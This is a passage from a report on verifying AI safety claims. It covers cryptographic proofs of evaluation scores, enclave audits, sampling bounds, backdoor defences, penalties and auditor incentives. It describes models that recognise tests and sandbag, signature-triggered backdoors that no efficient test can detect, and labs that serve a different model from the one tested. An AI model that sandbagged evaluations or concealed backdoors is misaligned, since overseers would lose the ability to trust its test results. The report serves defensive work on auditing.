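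They also consider how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust. The gateway for external cables would be a reasonable thing to test jointly, because neither country would have to expose a real data centre. Cankaya's team says that a basic demonstration needs only one server running a model, one gateway and one server to check the results. It estimates that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

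## Proving what a model is like, and not only what was run

An inspector could account for every GPU-hour in a country and still not know whether the models trained there were dangerous. Rules about dangerous models depend on claims about a model's properties, and the usual evidence for these claims is a test score. Laboratories run many of these tests themselves, and outsiders without the weights can't repeat them. Even if a laboratory reports a score honestly, the score is little evidence about the model it serves to users if that is a different model from the one tested.

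*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a "Volkswagen scenario", named after the carmaker whose diesel cars ran cleaner in tests than on the road. A vendor retrains a model to make it safer, which somewhat reduces its performance. The vendor reports the retrained model's safety results but then serves the original.

### A certificate for a score

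A laboratory could rule this out by proving the following statement:

There are weights W with fingerprint c and a test T with fingerprint t such that the model with weights W scores s on T.

With a secret test, South and colleagues' method could work like this:

1. The laboratory publishes a hash of its weights.
2. The auditor publishes a hash of the test and gives the questions to the laboratory, which could not have trained the committed model on them.
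3. The laboratory runs the model on every question and makes a zero-knowledge proof of each answer. Each proof contains the hash of the weights.
4. A final proof confirms that the other proofs are valid, that they all contain the same hash, and that the answers add up to the stated score. The laboratory publishes only this proof and the score.
5. If a customer later doubts a reply, the laboratory has to prove that the model with the same hash produces it.

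The laboratory could skip the fourth step and publish all the separate proofs. This takes less computation but reveals the model's answers, which a competitor might use to train a copy. But outsiders could also use the answers to look for faults that an overall score hides, such as a face-recognition system that works less well for some groups of people.

The public sees neither the weights nor the questions, but the laboratory has to see the questions to run the model on them, so an auditor can use each secret question only once.

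In 2024 the method worked only on tiny models. The most demanding example took 46 minutes and a 219-gigabyte key file to prove a single token from a language model with 250,000 parameters. At that rate, one machine would take 33 days to prove a reply of 1,024 tokens. As late as April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) described such proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. FlashProve has since proved replies of that length from a 400-billion-parameter model in about a minute each, but only for an integer version of the model. A safety test is a good use for a full proof, because the auditor needs the proof only once and nobody is waiting for the reply. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) likewise recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, and sampling for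 services with heavy traffic.

### Questions about the training data

Some rules concern what went into a model, and a test score provides little information about that. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system built to answer questions about both the data and the weights.

The developer first publishes a hash of every training example and takes the order of the examples from a public source of randomness. It then proves each training step and publishes a hash of the final weights. An auditor can then send any function F, and the developer returns F(data, weights) with a proof that it calculated the value correctly. For a copyright audit, F compares every training image with the image that a rights holder is worried about.

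ZkAudit worked for an image classifier designed for phones and a small recommender system. Proving one training step on one image took up to 328 seconds, while checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. The proofs require whole-number arithmetic, which lowered the classifiers' accuracy by less than one percentage point. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the price of an audit at between $0.42 and $8,456. For $0.42, an auditor could check whether the company was suppressing a given film by estimating, to within 5 percentage points, how highly the recommender ranked it. The most expensive audit measured how different training would change the recommendations, which required proving the training twice. The prices for whole training runs are estimates based on the cost of single steps.

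For a safety regulator, F might search the training data for papers on making pathogens more dangerous. The copyright audit cost about 10 cents per image, so auditing a billion documents at the same price would cost $100 million. Newer proof systems should reduce that considerably, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026), a survey, still rates training as substantially harder to prove than inference. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against poisoned data (examples planted or altered to change the model's behaviour). A laboratory could paraphrase the forbidden papers until F no longer detected them.

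### Matching the model tested to the model served

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to keep the auditor's questions secret from the laboratory, as OpenMined did in its pilots. The laboratory uploads its encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads encrypted questions and the code that marks the answers. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the code. It publishes this statement in a public log.

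When the laboratory later offers the model to customers, it loads the weights into another enclave, which starts only if their hash matches the log. Each customer receives a signed statement that lists the model's hash, its test score, the prompt and the reply. If the laboratory swapped in another model, it could no longer produce valid statements.

The prototype ran 500 questions from each of three public tests on Llama 3.1 8B, which Schnabl and colleagues compressed to 4 bits to fit an Amazon enclave without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, which matches a run on similar processors without an enclave. Even so, 500 answers of 1,024 tokens would cost about $30. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to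 about five times.

An auditor should refuse one feature of the protocol, which lets a laboratory have the enclave compress its model, test the compressed copy, and then serve the full model with the copy's score. In the prototype, the compressed Llama answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, while the 16-bit version on a GPU answered 58.9%, partly because it could process longer inputs. This is a case of what Ferrara warns about, testing one build and shipping another. The hash logged for the test should match the hash logged for the service.

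With that change, the method closes a gap in safety audits, because an outsider could confirm that the model with the good score is the one answering customers. The enclave also signs each reply as the model produces it. A zero-knowledge proof made afterwards shows only that the committed model can produce the same reply, a weakness that South and colleagues acknowledge. But relying on the enclave's signature means trusting the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon, so two rival states might still prefer the proof.

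### Three million tests to rule out one failure in a million

A certified score is still an execution claim, because it shows only that a model gave certain answers to a specific set of questions. A safety rule usually concerns how the model would answer questions that nobody has asked yet.

The sampling formula for random audits can close part of this gap. If an auditor draws n questions at random and every reply is harmless, then with 95% confidence the model's failure rate, the share of questions that get a dangerous reply, is at most about 3/n.

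After 500 harmless replies, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean six million dangerous replies a day for a service with a billion daily requests. The table shows how many tests it takes to rule out lower failure rates, and how long one GPU would need to prove the replies at FlashProve's 110 tokens a second, with 1,024 tokens per test.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests, all harmless | Time to prove them on one GPU | Failures still possible per billion requests |
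|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 8 hours | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | about 323 days | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 885 years | 1 |

A laboratory has enough computing power to do this. The hypothetical cluster of 100,000 GPUs could prove three million replies in about five minutes and three billion in a little over three days. Judging the replies would take much longer. A person who spent one minute on each would need 50,000 hours for three million, so software would have to judge most of them. If the software detects only 90% of dangerous replies, the bound rises to 3/(0.9n).

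### Choosing tests that resemble real use

The bound holds only if users draw their questions the way the auditor does, and an attacker does not draw questions at random. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to one in ten prompts written in an obscure language, and only one ordinary prompt in ten million is in that language. The overall failure rate is then one in 100 million. Three million random tests would have about a 3% chance of finding any failure, but a user who knows about the weakness would need about ten attempts.

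Choosing the test is therefore harder than proving the result. South and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model specifically to do well on the chosen tests, serve that same model, and pass every cryptographic check even though the model is bad. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about treaties. States might verify beyond doubt that a model scores below some limit on a risk test, but they would need a separate analysis to decide whether staying below that limit makes anyone safer.

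A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Schnabl and colleagues list deliberate underperformance among the problems for auditors, citing work by van der Weij and others, who found that language models can strategically do badly on evaluations. In a test for dangerous abilities, a model that does badly looks safe. If a model recognizes a share r of the tests and behaves well in all of them, its failure rate in real use could be as high as

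3 / (n × (1 − r)).

If the model recognizes 99% of the tests (r = 99%), three million harmless replies rule out only failure rates above one in 10,000, instead of one in a million. If the model recognizes every test, the replies rule out nothing. Auditors don't know r, and a certificate doesn't help them find it, because the certificate proves only that the model gave those replies, which is true whether or not the model recognized the tests.

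One remedy is to judge the model on its real conversations instead of special tests, so that it has no test to recognize. A laboratory could commit to the records of these conversations, and the auditor could then draw some at random and judge the replies. This would require access to customers' messages, probably inside an enclave, and it could only show how the model had behaved so far.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

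A dishonest developer could also build the difference in on purpose. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether a customer could always find one. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change a few digits of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it.

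They proved that a developer can use digital signatures to add such a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can check. The altered model checks whether certain small details of the input form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. An auditor who can only send inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. As far as cryptographers know, no computer can do that in a reasonable time, so even three billion tests would not help.

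An auditor who could read the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues looked for backdoors that stay hidden even from somebody with the weights and all the training data, and found them for two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, which pass the data through randomly chosen wave functions, and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The developer runs the normal training program on the normal data and tampers only with the supposedly random numbers at the start. The proofs depend on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) whose difficulty cryptographers already rely on.

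Goldwasser and colleagues did not extend this stronger result to large language models. But if its assumptions hold, the result rules out a general method for certifying from a model's weights alone that it has no backdoors.

### Partial answers to the backdoor problem

Verified training offers a fairly direct remedy for the attack on random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, or that several servers produce them jointly, and that the developer then prove it trained the model correctly from them. ZkAudit already uses public randomness to order the data, and it could use the same source to set the starting weights. This works when the customer decides how to train the model and the developer only does the computation. A frontier laboratory also chooses the architecture, the data and the training program, and Goldwasser and colleagues consider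 this case considerably harder.

Customers might instead try to damage a backdoor without finding it, by training the model a little further. The 2022 paper shows that the signature backdoor can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can disable a trigger, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a stronger trigger.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a better defence for some tasks. With certain functions, a user can work out the answer to one question from the answers to random ones. Suppose, for example, that a model is meant to compute 3x and give the remainder after dividing by 101, and a user wants the answer for x = 20 but suspects that 20 is a trigger. The user picks a random number, say 50, and asks about 50 and 70 instead. The correct answers are 49 and 8. Since 20 = 70 − 50, the answer for 20 is 8 −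 49 = −41, which is equivalent to 60 because adding 101 doesn't change the remainder. The model never receives 20, and if it is wrong on only a few inputs, it will almost always answer two random ones correctly.

The defence needs no access to the weights, but it works only if the correct answers have a suitable structure. Arithmetic has such a structure, but nobody has shown that judging whether a text helps someone build a weapon does, and it probably does not.

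A laboratory may also be the victim of a backdoor, for example if a foreign state plants poisoned documents in its training data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can act only through the labels of training examples cannot use cryptography to hide the rule that triggers the backdoor. The training program has to learn the rule from the attacker's labelled examples, so a rule too hard to learn could not be installed. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too. If the backdoor fires on 98% of triggers and misfires on 1% of other inputs, the defender's copy should be wrong on at most about 2% of inputs.

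In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defence succeeded or failed together. Both improved with more examples when the secret key was a single position in the text, but neither did better than chance when it was a random key of the kind cryptographers use.

This is encouraging for a laboratory that worries about its data. However, the defender still has to collect enough examples of the trigger, and the theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor. It offers much less to an inspector who distrusts the laboratory, because a laboratory can write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers, and Kaneko's result covers neither method.

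### Two rivals and a weak judge

*Refereed Learning*, by Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, extends the idea behind Verde from checking computations to comparing the quality of models. An auditor wants to know which of two models makes fewer mistakes, and can question the models but not inspect them. The auditor has two powerful helpers, who may lie but want opposite results. Finding the correct answer to a question is expensive. In the paper's example, the models predict how proteins interact, and each correct answer may take a laboratory experiment.

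If the two models differ on only one question in a billion, the judge would need about a billion random tests to see any difference. The two provers therefore help the judge find questions on which the models disagree. To make sure that a dishonest prover does not offer a biased selection, the judge checks claims about how many such questions there are.

Suppose there are eight possible questions, and the models disagree on one of the first four and one of the last four. A dishonest prover claims that they disagree on only one question, in the first half. The honest prover points to the second half, where the claimed count is zero. The dishonest prover must then say how many disagreements are in each quarter of the eight questions. It answers zero for both quarters of the second half, and the honest prover points to the quarter that contains the disagreement. After one more split, a single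 question remains, and the judge puts it to both models. Their answers differ, so the judge knows who lied. Each round halves the remaining questions, much as Verde's search halves the steps in dispute.

The judge repeats this kind of check to get a fair random sample of questions on which the models disagree. Each prover reports what it claims are the correct answers. If their reports conflict, the judge looks up one disputed answer and from then on relies on the prover who got it right. The judge then chooses the model with fewer mistakes in the sample.

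The main theorem puts a limit on how bad that choice can be. Let L(h) be the share of questions that model h gets wrong, and let the judge choose ε, the error it can accept. If at least one prover is honest, the chosen model h* very probably satisfies

L(h*) ≤ (1 + ε) × the smaller of L(h₀) and L(h₁).

The judge looks up only one correct answer to choose between the two models. The chosen model's error rate is guaranteed to be at most 1 + ε times the better model's. With ε = 0.1, the judge needs a sample of roughly a hundred questions, ignoring constant factors. If the better model is wrong once in a million questions, the chosen one is wrong at most 1.1 times in a million. When some mistakes are worse than others, as they are in safety, the guarantee weakens to a factor of 3 + ε.

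The main obstacle is the amount of work the provers must do. In general, they may have to put every possible question to both models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, so no laboratory or state could do this for a language model. The paper shows that some burden of this kind is unavoidable in the general case. A more practical version also allows a small fixed error, η. With η at one in a million and ε = 0.1, the provers would run both models on about 100 million random questions but establish the correct answer for only about a hundred. That could help where software can run the models but a panel of experts has to judge the replies. The questions would again be random, so they would miss a rare trigger.

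Rival laboratories or states could plausibly serve as the provers. Unlike Verde's providers, they would not need each other's weights, only the ability to query both models. The proof assumes that one prover is honest, although Canetti and colleagues think the protocols often still work when both act strategically and want opposite outcomes. Two companies competing for a contract fit that description, but two that both want to avoid regulation might each keep quiet about a danger their models share.

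The protocol also only compares models, so the better one may still be dangerous. The halving procedure could in principle count a single model's failures, with each prover disputing the other's total. But an honest prover would first have to know the true total, which again means trying every prompt.

A less ambitious contest would suit a treaty better. A single dangerous reply refutes the claim that a model never gives one, so a rival state could search for a prompt that produces such a reply and bring that prompt to the judge. The model's owner would then have to supply the model's reply and a proof that it came from the committed weights. The rival has a strong motive to search well, and neither side has to reveal its model. A failed search would be weaker evidence, because a backdoor based on signatures would also defeat the rival's search.

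## Penalties: forfeited deposits, fines and treaty sanctions

When a verifier catches a violation, the prover must face a penalty. Decentralized networks can't easily sue anonymous providers, so many require each provider to lock up a deposit, called a stake, in advance. If a check exposes cheating, the network confiscates some or all of the stake, a penalty known as slashing.

The size of the deposit depends on how often the network catches cheats. Suppose a provider gains g if it cheats and escapes, loses S if the network catches it, and faces a detection chance of q. Its average profit from cheating is

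(1 − q) × g − q × S.

Cheating doesn't pay when this is below zero, which means

S > g(1 − q)/q,  or equivalently  q > g/(g + S).

If faking a job saves a provider $1 and the network catches one fake in a hundred, the deposit has to exceed $99. If it catches one in ten, a little over $9 is enough. Withheld pay works the same way. BeeNet holds back about $14 of an owner's earnings, so if each fake saved the owner a tenth of a cent, it would need to catch only one fake in 14,000.

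### Proof of Sampling

In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) turned this condition into a protocol for Hyperbolic Labs, which builds a decentralized AI network. Their version for inference works as follows.

1. The user sends a request to a randomly chosen provider, which returns an answer and its hash.
2. With probability p, the protocol also sends the request to a second random provider. The first provider has already answered, so it can't behave well only when somebody is checking.
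3. If the two hashes match, both providers earn the same reward, R.
4. If the hashes differ, all the nodes in the network vote on who was wrong, and a verdict needs two-thirds of them. The dishonest provider loses its deposit, S.

Let C be the cost of computing an honest answer, and r the share of the network's nodes that the cheat controls. An honest provider makes R − C on a job. A cheat avoids the cost C, but an honest checker exposes it with probability p(1 − r), and it then loses both the reward and the deposit. Honesty therefore pays better when

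p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S)).

Suppose an answer costs 1 cent to compute and pays 2 cents, and a cheater controls a tenth of the nodes. The network then has to repeat about 1.1% of its jobs if the deposit is $1, or 56% if there is no deposit. The general protocol can also use several checkers, which makes it less likely that all of them are accomplices. It hides their answers from each other until everyone has finished, so a lazy checker can't copy.

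Zhang and Wang prove that honesty is then the only Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour alone. The proof assumes that two providers who are not colluding give matching answers only if both are honest. This assumption is doubtful for language models. In the paper's example of cheating, a provider runs Llama 2 13B in place of the 70B version. If two providers did this independently, with the same random seed and the exact arithmetic that the protocol requires, their hashes would match and both would get paid.

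The deposit calculation is easier to reuse for governance than the rest of the protocol because the protocol, like Verde, requires every provider to have a copy of the model.

### Deposits in practice

Gonka, a live network for AI inference, confiscates part of a provider's deposit for invalid answers or downtime. According to Gonka's *Collateral*, a provider without a deposit keeps only 20% of the weight that determines its rewards and votes. When a provider withdraws its coins, the network can still confiscate them during a waiting period of about a day. This prevents the provider from avoiding the penalty by cheating and leaving at once, but only if the network detects the cheating within that period.

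In Gonka's worked example, a provider with a weight of 1,000 needs a deposit of 3,360 ngonka, or 0.00000336 coins. Unless the example contains a mistake in the units, a deposit that small is unlikely to deter cheating. Gonka's *FAQ* says the network confiscates coins for invalid answers at most once per accounting period, which is about a day. After the first confiscation, a cheating provider can fake more answers in that period without risking more of its deposit, although too many invalid answers can get it removed from the network.

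Ethereum has a longer record of confiscating deposits, which it calls slashing. Its validators put up a deposit and sign votes on which transactions are valid. If a validator signs two conflicting votes for the same period, the two signatures prove the offence without anyone having to re-run anything. Unlock Blockchain, a trade publication, counted fewer than 500 slashed validators out of 1.2 million since 2020.

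On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 40 validators in one day. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) traced 39 of them to maintenance at the company Ankr, whose staff had started a second copy of the validators while the first was still running. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* put one validator's loss at 0.3 ether, or about $1,300. If the others lost as much, the total was more than $52,000.

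Ankr had made a mistake, not attempted fraud. SSV Labs could not immediately explain the remaining case, in which the blockchain held two conflicting votes but SSV Labs' own logs showed only one. Ethereum's software slashed all 40 validators regardless of why they had double-signed. Automatic punishment works here because the rule is clear, the evidence is conclusive and the loss is small. Few violations of an AI treaty would meet all three conditions.

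### A $14 billion temptation

Imagine a laboratory with a yearly turnover of $70 billion and a market value of $1.4 trillion. If secretly breaking a safety rule would add 1% to its value, g is $14 billion. A fine of 3% of turnover is $2.1 billion. The regulator then has to catch the violation with a probability of more than

14 / (14 + 2.1) = 87%.

Several laws now allow fines for large AI developers, and the European Union's AI Act sets the highest. Under the Act's *Article 101*, as amended up to July 2026, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

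Three American state laws cap fines at fixed dollar amounts. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The governor of Illinois signed the third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million in all three states, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a maximum of $3 million for later violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

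On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control'*, described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

| Rule | Highest fine for the imaginary laboratory | Detection needed to deter a $14 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | $2.1 billion | 87% |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million for a first violation | 99.993% |
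| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation | 99.993% |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | 99.993%, then 99.98% |
| White House accord | None | 100% |

BeeNet's deposit is 14,000 times what a cheat gains from one job, while the California fine in this example is one 14,000th of the laboratory's gain.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the state laws, because they mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and a company that files a report late gains far less than $14 billion. A prosecutor might also be able to count many violations separately, though it would take nearly 4,700 fines of $3 million to reach $14 billion. And a company caught lying about safety could lose customers and face lawsuits, which may cost it more than the fine. Still, these laws cover serious dangers. Illinois's SB 315 defines a catastrophic risk as one that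 could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, which is a thousand times the maximum fine for a first violation.

The formula also assumes that a laboratory loses its gain when the regulator catches it. A GPU owner does lose the gain, because the network withholds the pay, but a laboratory might keep what it learned from a forbidden training run and the customers it won. Cheating is then unprofitable only if q × S exceeds g, so a fine of $2.1 billion would not offset a gain of $14 billion even if detection were certain. The regulator would also have to take away the gain, for instance by forbidding the laboratory to use the model.

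### What could replace the deposit

A regulator could require the laboratory to deposit a bond with a bank. If the chance of detection were 50%, the bond would have to exceed $14 billion. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up that much money would cost the laboratory about $700 million a year. At a 10% chance of detection, the bond would have to exceed $126 billion, which is more than the laboratory's yearly turnover. A bond is therefore practical only when the chance of detection is already fairly high. Its main advantage over a fine is that the money is still available if the company goes bankrupt.

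Personal liability for executives would make the company's wealth matter less. In the example, an executive who owned 1% of the laboratory would gain $140 million from successful cheating. The company could pay the executive's fine, but the executive would have to serve any prison sentence personally. But a criminal court needs strong evidence of what the executive knew, and a mismatched hash doesn't show that. Executives could also protect themselves by arranging not to be told about the cheating.

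Losing access to customers may be the strongest threat. If the regulator could bar the laboratory from selling its models for a year, up to $70 billion of turnover would be at risk, and the probability of detection needed to deter cheating would fall to 14/(14 + 70), or about 17%. This overstates the loss a little because the laboratory would save the cost of serving those customers, but some of them would never come back, which would add to the loss. The threat would work only if the laboratory believed it, and the laboratory might doubt it because hospitals, banks and government departments that used its models would ask the regulator for an exception.

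In a treaty between states, the benefits each government gets from the agreement serve as its deposit. Punishing a cheater with export controls or by leaving the treaty also hurts the state that does it. A rival that secretly ran one training run slightly above the limit might reasonably doubt that anybody would leave the treaty over it, since leaving would free the rival to do much larger runs. Smaller penalties, such as extra inspections or a delayed delivery of chips, would be more believable. Decentralized networks also grade their penalties. The Polkadot blockchain's *Offenses and Slashes* matches three penalties (confiscation, suspension and loss of reputation) to the severity of the offence.

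### One false alarm a day

Suppose a monitoring system makes a million checks a day and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, or about once a day. If the prover breaks the rules once a year and the system detects every violation, there will be about 366 alarms a year, of which one is genuine. An automatic penalty would punish an innocent party more than 99% of the time. At 3% of turnover per alarm, the imaginary laboratory would lose a year's turnover in 34 days without having done anything wrong. One in a million is also an optimistic rate. The highest estimate of IMMACULATE's false-alarm rate, 6 in 100,000, would mean 60 false alarms a day.

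Better equipment will not prevent every false alarm, because the rules themselves can be faulty. In June 2026, Polkadot slashed honest operators after an election on the network failed. In a claim on the governance forum Polkassembly, one of them reports that the penalties forced him offline and that Polkadot's developers publicly blamed a bug introduced by a rule change. Gonka destroys confiscated coins, so it could compensate an innocent provider only with money from another source.

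People would also disagree about whether many AI violations had occurred. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues point out that when one node accuses another of a wrong answer, the blockchain record doesn't at first show whether the accused is cheating or the accuser is lying. Re-running the disputed step settles the matter only if honest machines get exactly the same result. EO's *On-chain-Subjective Slashing Framework* discusses networks that report outside facts such as prices. In these networks, the blockchain holds no evidence of the right answer, so people risk being slashed for honest mistakes. Whether a research project counts as forbidden capabilities work is a similar question, because there is no hash to compare.

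Courts are designed to hear arguments of this kind. Before fining a company under Article 101, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently, show it the preliminary findings and let it reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In such a process, Ankr could have explained its maintenance mistake, though a court might well have called it negligent.

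No such court has authority over states, and they can do far more damage by reacting too quickly. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as deliberate. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of escalation on ambiguous evidence.

The Solana blockchain leaves penalties to people instead of automatic rules, which makes it a closer model for a treaty. According to Helius, a company that runs services for Solana, honest participants can agree to restart the network without the offender's deposit. They can judge each case on its merits, but they have to organize after the damage is done. Helius also notes that they have never confiscated a validator's deposit, so the arrangement is largely untested.

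### From alarm to accusation

Under the investigation procedure that Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance, the prover would disclose more at each stage, until the investigation ended in a finding of either technical error or malice. He leaves the details open and asks for lessons from other kinds of arms control. One version might look like this:

1. The sealed computers repeat the failed check on the same record.
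2. They repeat it on different hardware, with different software.
3. The prover discloses related records, such as the jobs that ran just before and after on the same machines.
4. Inspectors from both sides visit the site, examine the equipment and question the staff.
5. A joint panel publishes its finding, and governments decide how to respond.

The first two stages require few resources and would catch most random faults. If a second check also gave a false alarm once in a million times, independently of the first, both would do so together once in a trillion. At a million checks a day, that is one false alarm about every 2,700 years. But a software bug affects every machine that runs the same program, so the second stage should use different software.

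A guilty prover would refuse to cooperate at the third stage, so refusal has to carry its own penalty. Under Article 101, the Commission can already fine a company for withholding documents, giving misleading information or denying access to a model, without first proving what the company was hiding.

The verifier can abuse the procedure too, since each stage shows it more of the prover's secrets. A state might raise false alarms to get its inspectors into a rival's data centre. Gonka found a partial remedy for groundless accusations. Its *Announcements* describe a rule, which went live in October 2026, that lets an approved challenger make a provider stop serving customers and prove its full computing capacity. The challenger must first lock up a payment, which the provider keeps if it passes. If the provider fails, the challenger gets the money back and the provider is penalized.

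States could compensate each other in the same way. Stopping the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 GPUs for a day would cost its owner $4.8 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. A government would willingly pay that to see a rival's secrets, so compensation would discourage routine harassment but not espionage. A yearly limit on visits would do more to prevent espionage.

The stages also take time, which a guilty prover can use to finish the forbidden work. The parties could agree to stop the machines in question after the second stage. This would prevent a guilty prover from gaining by delay, though an innocent one would lose a few days of computing.

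### When checkers stop checking

q has been a fixed number in the formulas so far, but it depends on people or companies continuing to do the checks. Delphi Digital's *Decentralized Inference* describes the verifier's dilemma, in which nobody checks if a check costs more than the checker can expect to earn from it. When a system deters cheating better, its checkers find less of it and lose interest sooner.

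Suppose a check costs $1 and a checker who finds a false answer earns $100. Checking pays only if more than 1% of answers are false. When cheating falls below 1%, checkers stop, providers notice and cheating rises again. The system settles at about

cheating rate = cost of a check / reward for a catch = 1%.

The deposit doesn't appear in this formula. Raising it would make providers more cautious for a while, but checkers would then check less until about 1% of answers were false again. A larger deposit reduces cheating in the long run only if it also raises the reward, for example because the checker receives a share of what the network confiscates. Zhang and Wang cite earlier research finding that most existing decentralized systems reach this kind of equilibrium, where everyone's best strategy is to cheat some of the time. Proof of Sampling avoids it by choosing the checkers itself and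 paying them for every check, whatever they find.

Other networks plant errors for checkers to find. Truebit, a protocol that Teutsch and Reitwießner described in 2017, occasionally requires a provider to submit a wrong answer and pays a large prize to whoever catches it. If one answer in 50 is a planted error and the prize is $100, a checker earns $2 on average for a check that costs $1, even if no provider cheats. The network can also penalize a checker who approves a planted error, because it already has the correct answer.

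### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duty begins on 1 January 2028 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary of the audit report must be published within 30 days (Carahsoft, *Illinois SB 315*).

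These rules stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares, but the developer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee. A network's checker earns $100 by finding a false answer, whereas a company's auditor earns the same fee whether or not it finds anything, and can lose money by reporting a serious violation, because the client may leave. Professional pride and the fear of lawsuits or of losing other clients after a scandal encourage auditors to find and report violations, but a careful audit costs more than a superficial one.

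Evidence from pollution audits suggests that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit don't pay them directly. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some factories, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI regulator could similarly collect the fees from developers and assign the auditors itself. DLA Piper describes a proposal for the federal government to license and oversee the organizations that audit frontier developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar system. Licensing would let the government exclude bad auditors,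 but under the federal proposal developers would still hire the auditors.

Planted errors would also help here. A regulator could put 20 false entries into the computing records that an auditor receives, such as a job with the wrong model or an impossible number of GPU-hours. An auditor who finds 18 of them probably catches about 90% of errors of that kind, and one who finds three has not done the work. The regulator could then use the measured catch rate in the sampling formula instead of a guess. The planted entries must resemble real violations, and the developer must not know which they are, or it could warn the auditor it has hired.

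The treaty version needs one more safeguard, because a state caught with a false record could claim it was planted as a drill. Before each inspection, the office that plants the errors should give both sides a salted hash of the complete list of planted errors. After the inspection, the office reveals the list, and any false record that isn't on it goes to the first stage of the investigation.
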